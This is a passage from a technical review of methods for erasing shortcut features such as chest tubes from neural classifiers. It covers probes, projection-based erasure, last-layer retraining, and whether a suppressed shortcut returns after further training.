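Image networks also have overlapping parts. Kousar and Zia found that disabling one block in MambaVision-T did about as much damage as a shuffled change of the same size. The network has six attention blocks and six blocks that use a Mamba mixer, which reads the patches as a sequence. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, disabling all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, 7.0 times the sum of the losses from disabling them one at a time. Disabling all six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of their individual losses.

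Several changes at once might compound like this whatever the blocks contain, so the control again used changes of the same size. It shuffled the channels in the same way for all blocks of a stage, which kept the changes pointing in related directions. The control changes also compounded, but only to 2.5 and 1.6 times the sum. When pairs of blocks were disabled, nine of the 66 possible pairs had a significant joint effect, always between blocks of the same type. But for three of the four strongest pairs, the shuffled control reproduced nearly all of the effect.

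These blocks therefore carry overlapping content, and removing one does little damage partly because others still have it. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining blocks changed their output in response or were already doing the same work. It concerns ordinary object recognition, but Tsoy and Konstantinov's results on image shortcuts also pointed to overlap between blocks. If several blocks carry an artifact, pruning it from one block at a time could make each one look unimportant.

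### Reading the property again at later layers

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether later layers recover a removed property. Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's activations and measures how the model's behavior changes. In one experiment, they used INLP to remove a property from the output of one BERT layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and trained a new linear probe for the property at each later layer. They did this for coarse part of speech (12 categories), names of people and places, and the beginnings and ends of phrases.

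How well BERT's later layers rebuilt part-of-speech information depended on whether the word was visible or masked in the input. When the word was visible and the information was removed from any of the first seven layers, probes at later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than in the unmodified model. After removal from the upper layers, the loss was 17 to 46 points. When the word was masked and had to be inferred from context, the pattern reversed. After removal from the second layer, later probes reached only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, close to the 32 percent from always predicting the most common category.

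A likely reason is that a visible word mostly determines its own part of speech. INLP hides the part of speech from linear probes but leaves much of the word's identity, which later layers can use to recover it. When the word is masked, later layers don't have its identity to use. An image artifact such as a tube resembles the visible word, because the tube's edges and brightness may survive a projection that hides the label "tube".

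The projection acted on the layer's complete output, so the skip connection doesn't explain the recovery. But BERT adds special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, and the team didn't project those. Attention could have copied information from them back into the words, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the recovery came that way.

INLP also removed more than the property. For coarse part of speech, it removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions in the experiment with visible words. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the basic test, which removes a property from BERT's final activations and measures how often the model still predicts the right word. They compared each method with a control that removed the same number of random directions. This table gives the accuracy for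 visible words, in percent. The unmodified model reaches 94.1.

| Property removed | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

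For the fine categories, INLP did less damage than the random control, so its large effect isn't evidence that BERT depends on part-of-speech information. The two more precise methods provide that evidence, because their random controls did almost no harm. These tests removed the property at the end of the network, where no later layer could recover it. Still, they suggest that the recovery figures in *Amnesic Probing* are too low for a projection that removes only a few directions, since INLP also destroyed information that later layers could have used to rebuild the property.

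An experiment in *LEACE* used a projection to erase part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, then let the rest of the network run. Erasing it from layers before the eighth hardly changed BERT's word predictions, and erasing it from the eleventh harmed them most. The early layers may hold part of speech in a form that BERT doesn't use, or later layers may have rebuilt it. Measuring only the output can't distinguish these explanations.

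*Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) used INLP on a translation model to remove the difference between idioms the model had paraphrased and idioms it had translated word for word, then counted how often the model switched to a word-for-word translation. Intervening in the lower layers generally worked best, and including the sixth layer made the results worse, though results varied considerably between languages. One possible reason the choice of layers matters is that higher layers recover the removed information.

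The same approach would work for a chest X-ray classifier. One would project out the tube direction at one layer, at every position and after the skip connection, then train linear probes for the tube at each later layer and score them within each diagnosis. The probes should be linear so that a rising score shows that the network's own layers have made the tube easier to read. In the example with a and b, a linear probe's AUROC rises from 0.5 at the repaired layer to 1 at the next, while a small neural network could reach 1 at both and would reveal no change. Running the same probes on the unrepaired network, and after removing a random direction, would show how much of the original signal had returned.

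### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a property, one response is to erase it at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The procedure fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, applies it, runs the second layer on the erased activations, fits a new eraser there, and continues through the last layer.

The order matters because an eraser fitted on the original network may remove the wrong direction once an earlier layer has changed. If the two ReLUs above are joined by a third unit that passes on t unchanged, the group means in this layer differ by (1, 1, 1) in the original network. After the previous layer is repaired, t is always 0 and the difference becomes (1, 1, 0). Projecting out the old direction (1, 1, 1) then leaves (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), which has 58 percent of the difference's length, so a linear probe can still detect the tube.

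Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on seven LLaMA and Pythia language models by erasing part-of-speech information from the input of every block, directly after normalization. They fitted each eraser on about 4.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) and evaluated the models on another 4.2 million. The metric was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using a model's predictions, so lower is better. The table also shows SAL, an earlier erasure method that doesn't account for correlations between units, and a baseline that predicts tokens only from how common they are.

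| Model | Unchanged | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
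| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions at every layer did almost nothing, so the damage comes from the directions tied to part of speech. Erasing those directions at every layer did much more damage than erasing a single early layer of BERT. This fits the idea that later layers can recover what an early erasure removes unless they are erased too, but the comparison is loose because the models and measures differ. Three of the four Pythia models also ended up worse than the frequency baseline. A model that lacked only grammatical categories should still be able to use word frequencies, so scrubbing probably damaged other abilities as well.

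Scrubbing also allows the network to recompute the artifact between two erasures. In the example with two ReLUs, pictures with a tube produce (2, 0) or (0, 2) in the second layer, and pictures without one produce (0, 0). Projecting out the mean difference (1, 1) leaves the pictures with a tube on both sides of the others, as it did with the left-hand and right-hand watermarks. The absolute difference between the two units is still 2 with a tube and 0 without, and the next pair of ReLUs can compute it. Every layer passes the linear test right after its erasure, but information about the tube survives to the end in nonlinear form.

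The language-model experiments don't show how often this happens, because they measured prediction quality and did not train nonlinear probes on the scrubbed activations. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech. The presence or absence of an artifact would be such a concept, and scrubbing it would remove a single direction per layer.

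## Does the classifier still use what a probe can read?

A probe can detect a tube in the classifier's activations even if the tube doesn't affect the diagnosis, and it can miss a tube that does. Checking a repair therefore requires testing both what the activations contain and what affects the output.

### Four combinations

Suppose half of all patients have a pneumothorax (W = 1) and half have a tube (Z = 1), independently of each other. The table shows four tiny networks, each with one layer and an output. The probe's only input is the layer.

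| Case | Layer | Output | Probe's AUROC for the tube | Effect of adding a tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | (W, Z) | W + Z | 1 | raises every output by 1 |
| Encoded, not used | (W, Z) | W | 1 | none |
| Used, not encoded | 1 if exactly one of W and Z is 1, otherwise 0 | the same number | 0.5 | changes every output |
| Neither | W | W | 0.5 | none |

In the third network, adding a tube turns a sick patient's 1 into a 0 and a healthy patient's 0 into a 1. As in He and colleagues' example, even an unlimited probe cannot detect the tube from this number alone. Inserting a tube reveals the dependence because it compares two pictures of the same patient, whereas the probe has to detect the tube without access to the same patient's activations when no tube is present.

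A classifier like this would be useless, but a weak probe can miss a more plausible shortcut. Suppose a unit's activation is (2W − 1)(1 + Z), so a tube doubles the unit's value. Sick patients get 2 with a tube and 1 without, and healthy patients get −2 and −1. A classifier that predicts pneumothorax when the activation is above 1.5 detects every case with a tube and misses every case without one. But the mean activation is 0 in both tube groups, so linear guardedness holds and a linear probe for the tube has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that takes the absolute value would detect every tube. A probe can also miss a shortcut because it reads the wrong layer, such as a repaired layer that a skip connection bypasses.

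Conversely, a repair may even be meant to leave an artifact readable but harmless. Dreyer and colleagues put a timestamp on half of the ImageNet training pictures of tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet's 1,000 classes also include "digital clock", and a network needs to recognize digits to identify clocks. Only the "tench" score should ignore the timestamp. P-ClArC, which applies its projection for every class, lowered accuracy on the classes whose scores normally rise when a timestamp appears. A repair aimed only at "tench" preserved that accuracy. After such a repair, a probe should still be able to detect the timestamp.

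### Suppressed and removed reliance

A repair has suppressed a network's reliance on an artifact if the output no longer responds to it but the network still holds what it needs to respond. It has removed the reliance if the network no longer holds this either. Five tests help to tell these outcomes apart. The first three concern the output:

- **Inserting or deleting the artifact.** The answer should stay the same when the artifact appears in a test picture or disappears from it. The edit has to be visible, however. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that a black timestamp on a dark background barely changes the activations. Deletion can mislead as well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on pairs of pictures stacked vertically, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the misleading feature. Blacking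 out the digit doesn't make it neutral, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and an empty field may therefore look like a 1.
- **Accuracy where artifact and label disagree.** This means scoring each combination of label and artifact separately, such as pneumothorax without a tube. The lowest of these scores is the worst-group accuracy. A low score can also mean that the network is bad at the real task.
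- **Sensitivity along the artifact direction.** This is the slope of the output as the activations move along the CAV. Dreyer and colleagues summarize it with a TCAV score, the share of pictures with the artifact for which the slope is positive, and treat 0.5 as ideal. The score ignores the size of the slopes. If they are all +0.001, it is 1, and if half are +5 and half are −5, it is 0.5.

The other two concern what the network still holds:

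- **A fresh probe**, about as strong as the layers that follow the repair.
- **A retrained output layer.** One freezes the rest of the network, trains a new output layer on the original biased data, and checks whether the worst-group accuracy collapses again.

A network that passes the first three tests but fails either of the last two has suppressed its reliance. Removal requires passing all five. The last two need a baseline, because even untrained networks carry hospital signatures. A network of the same design trained on clean images could also learn to use a tube if its output layer were then trained on biased ones, so a repaired network should not have to do better than that one.

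### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) changes only how the output layer weights the activations it receives. It replaces the output layer of a normally trained network with a new one, trained on a small set of images in which every combination of label and artifact is equally common.

This can work because a network that has learned a shortcut has often learned the right feature too. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues compared networks trained on photographs with different proportions of birds on matching backgrounds. They tested these networks on ordinary photographs and on the same birds against plain gray.

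| Share of matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, photographs | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network had seen no birds on the wrong background in training and misclassified most of one group of such birds, but it recognized birds on gray almost as well as the first network did. All three had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of this skill. Networks trained on the stacked pictures without ImageNet weights gave similar results. When the digit on top always matched the label in training, they misclassified every picture in the worst group. A logistic regression on the last convolutional layer could still recover the true feature if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. For harder photographs of cars and trucks, it could do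 so only if the digit sometimes disagreed with the label in training. When the digit always matched, the network had not learned a feature that a new output layer could use.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy on all four standard benchmarks, two with images and two with text. It lowered average accuracy on all four, because shortcuts help on data that resemble the training set.

| Benchmark | Misleading feature | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
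|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair color | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, whether sentences contradict | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The output layer can change while the activations stay the same. Suppose the last layer has one unit with value W (1 if the patient is sick, 0 if healthy) plus normal noise of standard deviation 0.5, and another with value Z (1 if the patient has a tube, 0 if not). Half of the patients are sick, and in the biased data tube and diagnosis agree for 95 percent of patients in each class. A least-squares classifier weights each unit by the difference between its class means, divided by its variance within a class. This gives 1/0.25 = 4 for the disease unit and 0.9/0.0475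 ≈ 19 for the tube unit. With the threshold halfway between the classes, at about 11.5, a sick patient without a tube scores 4 on average and is classified as healthy. Overall accuracy is 95 percent, but the classifier is wrong for nearly every patient whose tube status and diagnosis disagree.

In balanced data, the tube unit has the same mean in both classes, so the classifier's weight on it falls to 0. Accuracy is then 84 percent in all four groups. The tube unit itself doesn't change, and a probe finds every tube both before and after the weight falls.

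The same argument applies to any network repaired with DFR. DFR leaves the last layer's input unchanged, so a new probe trained on that input must get the same score, apart from random variation in training. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) makes this point about linear decodability, and adds that retraining more layers may or may not suppress the misleading feature. Retraining the output layer on the biased data should also bring the shortcut back, since that is how the original output layer came to rely on it. DFR therefore suppresses reliance on the shortcut but can't remove it.

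Most measurements in this line of work concern the true feature. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained output layers on balanced data and found that the true feature was about as usable after ordinary training as after training designed to protect the worst group. This suggests that the protective training helps largely by changing how the output layer weighs the features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also measured the misleading feature, by retraining the output layer to compute that feature alone. Its experiments used artificial data in which the link between the misleading feature and the label could be adjusted. When the link was strong, and repair therefore most needed, the misleading feature remained easy to decode even after long training. When the link was weak (about 0.6 on the paper's scale), the misleading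 feature became harder to decode as the network learned the true one.

Changing only the last layer has limits even as a way to suppress a shortcut. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. An ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4 percent of pictures with such a conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 percent by retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures, while a network trained entirely on those altered pictures reached 81.4 percent.

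### Fixing a direction or penalizing it

P-ClArC holds the position along the artifact direction v constant, so for a shift of any size c,

f(h(x + cv)) = f(h(x))

where h is the projection and f is the rest of the network. The guarantee covers large shifts as well as small ones, but only along v. If inserting a tube also moves the activations in other directions, f can respond to that part as before.

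Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) changes the weights of the later layers instead. It freezes everything up to the CAV's layer and trains the rest with an additional loss:

L = (∇f(a) · v)²

Here a is the list of activations for one picture, and ∇f(a) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each activation. The loss is the squared slope along v, so training pushes this slope toward zero.

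With several classes, the method multiplies each class score by a factor and adds the results. A factor of 1 for "tench" and 0 for every other class restricts the repair to "tench". To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues randomly set each factor to +1 or −1 for every picture, which they found to work better than using 1 throughout. One likely reason is that slopes can cancel when every factor is 1. If a tube changes the "pneumothorax" score with slope 3 and the "healthy" score with slope −3, the plain sum has slope 0 and no penalty. With random signs, the slope of the sum is 0 half of the time and 6 or −6 otherwise, so the average penalty, which is the average squared slope, is 18, the sum of the two squared slopes.

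A zero slope rules out a response only to small changes. Suppose clean pictures lie at position 0 along v, pictures with a tube lie at 6, and the later layers compute

g(t) = ReLU(t − 2) − ReLU(t − 4)

from the position t. This function is 0 up to t = 2, rises to 2 at t = 4 and stays there. The slope is zero at both 0 and 6, so the penalty is zero, but a tube still raises the output by 2. If only a linear output layer follows, the slope is the same everywhere, and a zero slope then also rules out a response to large shifts along v. Dreyer and colleagues fitted their CAVs at the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, nonlinear layers come after it, so the gap between small and large changes could matter there.

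Their insertion tests suggest that the classifier seldom used what a probe could still read. The tests used four artifacts: brighter hand X-rays, a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin photographs, the timestamp, and shirt collars, which rarely appear with blond hair in CelebA. Each table cell gives the percent accuracy on clean pictures, then on pictures with the artifact.

| Network and artifact | No repair | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
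|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, brightness | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG-16, hidden message | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| VGG-16, collar | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, hidden message | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 |

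RR-ClArC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in all six rows, but it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin photographs by 5.5 points. P-ClArC did as well on VGG-16 with brighter X-rays, but it made EfficientNet-B0 nearly useless on skin photographs, where the direction it removes evidently also mattered for the diagnosis.

The TCAV scores also differed between the methods. Over all twelve combinations of network and artifact, they ranged from 0.39 to 0.76 after RR-ClArC and from 0.02 to 1.00 after P-ClArC. The P-ClArC scores must describe the layers after the projection, because the slope through the projection itself is exactly zero. Removing the projection would make those layers respond to the artifact direction again. For VGG-16 with brighter X-rays, accuracy after P-ClArC was nearly the same with and without the artifact, but the TCAV score was still 0.66. P-ClArC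 had therefore suppressed this network's reliance on the artifact without changing the layers that produced it.

RR-ClArC leaves the activations at the CAV's layer unchanged, so a new probe there scores as high as before. It is an open question whether the retrained later layers lose the artifact, because neither accuracy nor TCAV measures this.

### The repairs on small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs in 2026 under conditions closer to those of a hospital with few images. All of them started from the same ResNet-18 networks, trained from scratch on five collections:

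- Squares, artificial pictures in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is misleading.
- CelebA faces, smiling or not, with a watermark that is more opaque in one class.
- CelebA faces, blond or not, with gender as the misleading feature.
- Camelyon17, tissue slides with or without breast cancer, whose color depends on the hospital.
- Follicles, 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, in which size goes with the stage of growth but doesn't define it.

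They built two versions of each collection except Follicles, with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the misleading feature matched the label in 98 percent of pictures. In the asymmetric version, it was rare in one class and present in half of the other. The rarest combinations of label and feature had only eight training and two validation pictures each.

Two of the methods are new here. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) trains all layers and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters pictures to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the alteration probably affected only the artifact, and CFKD adds the picture to the training data with its original label.

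The table shows average group accuracy in percent, which is the mean of the accuracies in the four combinations of label and artifact. The bottom row averages the nine datasets, and the repairs are ordered from highest average to lowest.

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
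| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
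| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

P-ClArC improved the average on every dataset, but often left much of the shortcut in place. On symmetric Squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8 to 37.3 percent, while CFKD reached 88.3 percent. Delzer and Bender also trained the layers after the projection for up to 25 epochs (passes through the training data), so the gain isn't due to the projection alone.

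DFR did much worse here than in its original tests. Delzer and Bender suggest that retraining only the last layer may not be enough for simple features. Their CFKD results count against this explanation. CFKD also retrained only the last layer, but it reached 94.5 percent on symmetric Squares, compared with 52.1 percent for DFR, so the networks' last layers evidently received enough information about the small square.

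Their other explanation fits better. To give all methods the same data, they had DFR reuse training pictures, just 32 on most datasets, and the networks usually classified all of these correctly already. The training signal from a picture is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer, so a picture with a predicted probability of 0.999 for the right class has 1/500 the influence of one at 0.5. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 pictures and the network initially got only 81.6 percent of them right, DFR came second. Kirichenko and colleagues had avoided the problem by using separate validation pictures.

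CFKD had an advantage over the others because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Even so, its success shows that a classifier can lose most of its reliance on a shortcut while the activations entering its last layer stay unchanged. A new probe trained on those activations would score the same before and after CFKD, the best-performing repair in the study.

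The choice of settings is another source of error. In a symmetric dataset, the rare combinations have only four validation pictures, and a classifier that guessed on them would get all four right one time in 16. P-ClArC can be run with 13 layers, two classes for fitting the CAV, two kinds of CAV and three ways of summarizing a channel, which makes 156 settings. If all of them guessed, about ten would get all four pictures right. On asymmetric Blond, a projection at layer 1 did best on the validation pictures, but layer 6 was best on the test pictures.

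The table also covers only the case where someone has labeled the misleading feature in every picture, which CFKD doesn't require. When Delzer and Bender instead obtained these labels by clustering heatmaps of what the network responded to, RR-ClArC's score on Follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, below the unrepaired network's score.

All of these results concern what the classifiers use. What the repairs do to the information itself follows partly from their design:

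| Repair | Inserting the artifact | Fresh probe | New output layer trained on biased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | No effect along v, but any other shift still counts | Weaker after the projection, often above chance | Can use whatever the projection left |
| Unit pruning | No effect through the pruned units | Weaker, depending on the other units | Can use the remaining units |
| RR-ClArC | Little effect along v if the later layers are nearly linear | Unchanged at the CAV's layer | Can use whatever the retrained layers still pass on |
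| DFR, and CFKD as tested here | Depends on the new output weights | Unchanged at the last layer | Brings the shortcut back |
| Group DRO | Depends on the training | Could rise or fall | Depends on the training |

### Patient characteristics in chest X-rays

The same distinction matters when the readable feature is a patient's race or sex rather than an artifact. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, asked whether disease classifiers use such information. They concluded that training a new output layer to predict the characteristic can't answer this by itself. They combined it with other checks, including resampling the test sets so that the groups had similar populations and disease rates. Resampling removed part of the difference in error rates between groups.

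Chest tubes pose the same difficulty. The neural network's pneumothorax scores still correlated with tubes after LEACE, but it may only have been detecting the disease. Erasing the tube from an X-ray and scoring the image again would show whether the network still uses the tube, provided that the edit leaves the lung unchanged.

### Image generators

Developers of image generators face a similar question when they try to stop a model from producing a certain object or style. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways this can succeed. The edit may interfere with how the prompt guides the model, so that the model steers away from the concept but could still draw it, or it may make the model unlikely to produce the concept under any guidance. To tell the two apart, they use other tests besides adversarial prompts, such as giving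 the model part of a picture that contains the concept or changing the steps through which it generates an image.

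## Does the shortcut come back when the model is trained further?

A hospital that adopts a repaired classifier may train it further on its own X-rays, for example to adapt it to a different scanner. This changes the weights that the repair was designed for. If the repair only suppressed the network's reliance on chest tubes, that reliance can return, even with the projection still in place.

### How the artifact leaves the projected direction

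A small linear network shows the mechanism. Each patient has a diagnosis s, which is 1 for pneumothorax and −1 for a healthy lung. The X-ray provides two numbers. The first, d, measures the visible signs of disease and equals s plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The second, a, is 1 with a tube and −1 without. The first layer, or encoder, turns them into two activations:

x₁ = b₁d + b₂a and x₂ = a

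At the start b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so x₁ represents the disease and x₂ the tube. A projection fixes x₂ at 0. The output is then 0.5x₁, the best linear prediction of s from d alone, and inserting a tube does not change it.

Now someone trains the encoder on new X-rays in which tube and diagnosis agree for 95 percent of patients, and leaves the projection and the output weight as they are. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to b₂ is

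0.5 × E[(0.5d − s)a] = 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.9) = −0.225

The slope is negative, so gradient descent raises b₂. The slope for b₁ is zero at this point, so the first training step only adds the tube to x₁.

| | Before further training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights (b₁, b₂) | (1, 0) | (0.32, 1.51) |
| Artifact direction in the activations | (0, 1) | (1.51, 1) |
| What the projection leaves of it | (0, 0) | (1.51, 0) |
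| Sick patients without a tube classified correctly | 84% | 0.01% |

The artifact direction has turned by 57 degrees, but the projection still removes the old direction. The classifier now misses nearly every untreated patient.

Two changes to the setup would prevent this. If the encoder stays frozen, x₁ never receives information about the tube, and no later weight can restore it. If tubes are equally common in both diagnoses in the new X-rays, the slope for b₂ is zero, so b₂ doesn't change.

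Delzer and Bender therefore advise updating only the layers after the projection when training a network that has undergone P-ClArC. They warn that the network may otherwise learn activations in which the artifact no longer lies along the CAV. They base this on a geometric argument and do not test it. Freezing the earlier layers protects a real network less than the one in the example, because a projection usually leaves traces of the artifact that the later layers can learn to use.

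Some evidence suggests that directions move in image classifiers. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) trained classifiers on one task and then another, and used a sparse autoencoder to count the concepts active on pictures from the first task. In most setups the count fell after the second task. A large share of the missing concepts reappeared when a linear map translated the new activations back into the old coordinates. These were ordinary visual concepts, but a CAV fitted before further training could become outdated in the same way.

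### Why relearning can be cheap

In the example, the encoder already had a working tube detector, so training only had to connect it to x₁. A network that had never learned about tubes would also have to learn the detector.

Suppose an early layer detects tubes with strength q, and a weight b connects this detector to x₁, so the tube's total weight is qb. The pull on b is 0.225q, and the pull on q is 0.225b. A repaired network might start with q = 1 and b = 0, while a network that never learned to detect tubes might start with q = 0.01 and b = 0. If the factor of 0.225 stayed constant while both weights trained, the repaired network would reach a total weight of 0.5 about 11 times faster.

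In practice, the factor shrinks as the classifier's errors shrink, so a classifier that already labels the new pictures correctly is unlikely to return to the shortcut.

### The relearning test

How fast a shortcut returns can be evidence of what the repair left behind, but only when compared with a network that never had the shortcut. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) added a marker to every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones, then fine-tuned language models that had not been trained on the marker before. The smallest model's accuracy on balanced test data fell from about 0.87 to 0.51. If a repaired model's accuracy had fallen as much, someone might have blamed the repair, although the new data alone were enough to cause the drop.

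For a chest X-ray classifier, the test could run as follows:

1. Train a comparison network of the same design on X-rays without tubes, or with tubes equally common in both diagnoses.
2. Pick a small set of new X-rays in which tube and diagnosis go together.
3. Train the repaired network and the comparison network on this set, with the same order, settings and trainable layers.
4. After every few steps, insert tubes into X-rays that neither network has trained on, and record how much the output changes.
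5. Repeat with other small sets and average the results.

Suppose that after further training on 50 pictures, adding a tube to a picture raises the predicted probability of a pneumothorax by 30 percentage points in the repaired network and by 12 in the comparison network. The residue of the old shortcut then accounts for 18 of the 30 points, and the other 12 are what any such network would have learned from those pictures.

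Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data, uses the same standard. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning in a language model as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the data. Ideally, the retrained model would not produce the deleted content after further training on harmless text, but the unlearned model tends to recover it.

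The two networks need to be equally good at the real task, because the shortcut improves predictions more if the repair has damaged the disease signal. In the linear example, raising the variance of the noise in d from 1 to 3 raises the covariance between the tube and the classifier's errors from 0.45 to 0.675 in absolute value. A repair that erased the tube perfectly but harmed the disease signal would look as if it had left some information about the tube behind.

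Likewise, a slow return is weak evidence of removal if the repair pushed the output hard against the artifact, as a new output layer with a negative weight on tubes would. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar, fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted, and then trained it on the full grammar again. It counted the steps until the network used the deleted rules nearly as often as the grammar calls for. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer the rules took to return. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning the rules took more steps than learning them from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression.

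### What experiments on image classifiers cover

No published study appears to have tested this on an image classifier after projecting out or pruning an artifact. The closest experiments each cover only part of the test.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that clean the activations of a large pretrained network without retraining it. Its benchmark, UrbanCars, has two misleading features, the background and an object that appears beside the car. After one such method, PRISM, a newly trained linear output layer classified 3.23 percent of the worst group correctly, compared with 38.71 percent for the same kind of layer trained on the untouched activations. The methods that performed worse than no repair used a language model to name the misleading attribute, and giving them the true attribute in words did not close the gap. Weakening one shortcut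 probably pushed the new layer toward the other. The experiment shows that a repair can fail as soon as someone trains on top of it, but it changed only the output layer and had no comparison network free of the shortcuts.

*SWiFT* (2025) trained biased classifiers further on balanced data, which should help reduce bias. Training the whole network gave inconsistent results and sometimes made it less fair. Retraining only the last layer generally worked better. The paper's explanation is that the network may overfit to the biased features it already has.

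A third study, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), concerns whole classes rather than artifacts, but it shows why checking only a model's outputs can't replace a relearning test. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch without the classes to be forgotten were right on 0 percent of the pictures from those classes and 94.7 percent of the others. Fine-tuning only the output layer of a fully trained network on the remaining classes gave almost the same result, 0 and 93.2 percent. The layers before the output had not changed, so they still held everything they had learned about the missing classes.

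### Shortcuts that survive a change of task

The oldest relevant experiments on images start from a biased network that nobody has repaired, and ask whether training on a new task washes the bias out. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a linear argument that it may not. For a logistic classifier, each training picture x with label y changes the weights in proportion to

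(σ(wᵀx) − y)x

where σ turns a score into a probability. The change always points along the picture itself. If none of the new X-rays shows a tube, and tubes have an axis of their own on which these X-rays are all 0, the weight on that axis never changes. Training on clean pictures then leaves the old shortcut exactly as strong as it was. It also follows that a weight of zero stays zero, so a perfect repair would survive this kind of training.

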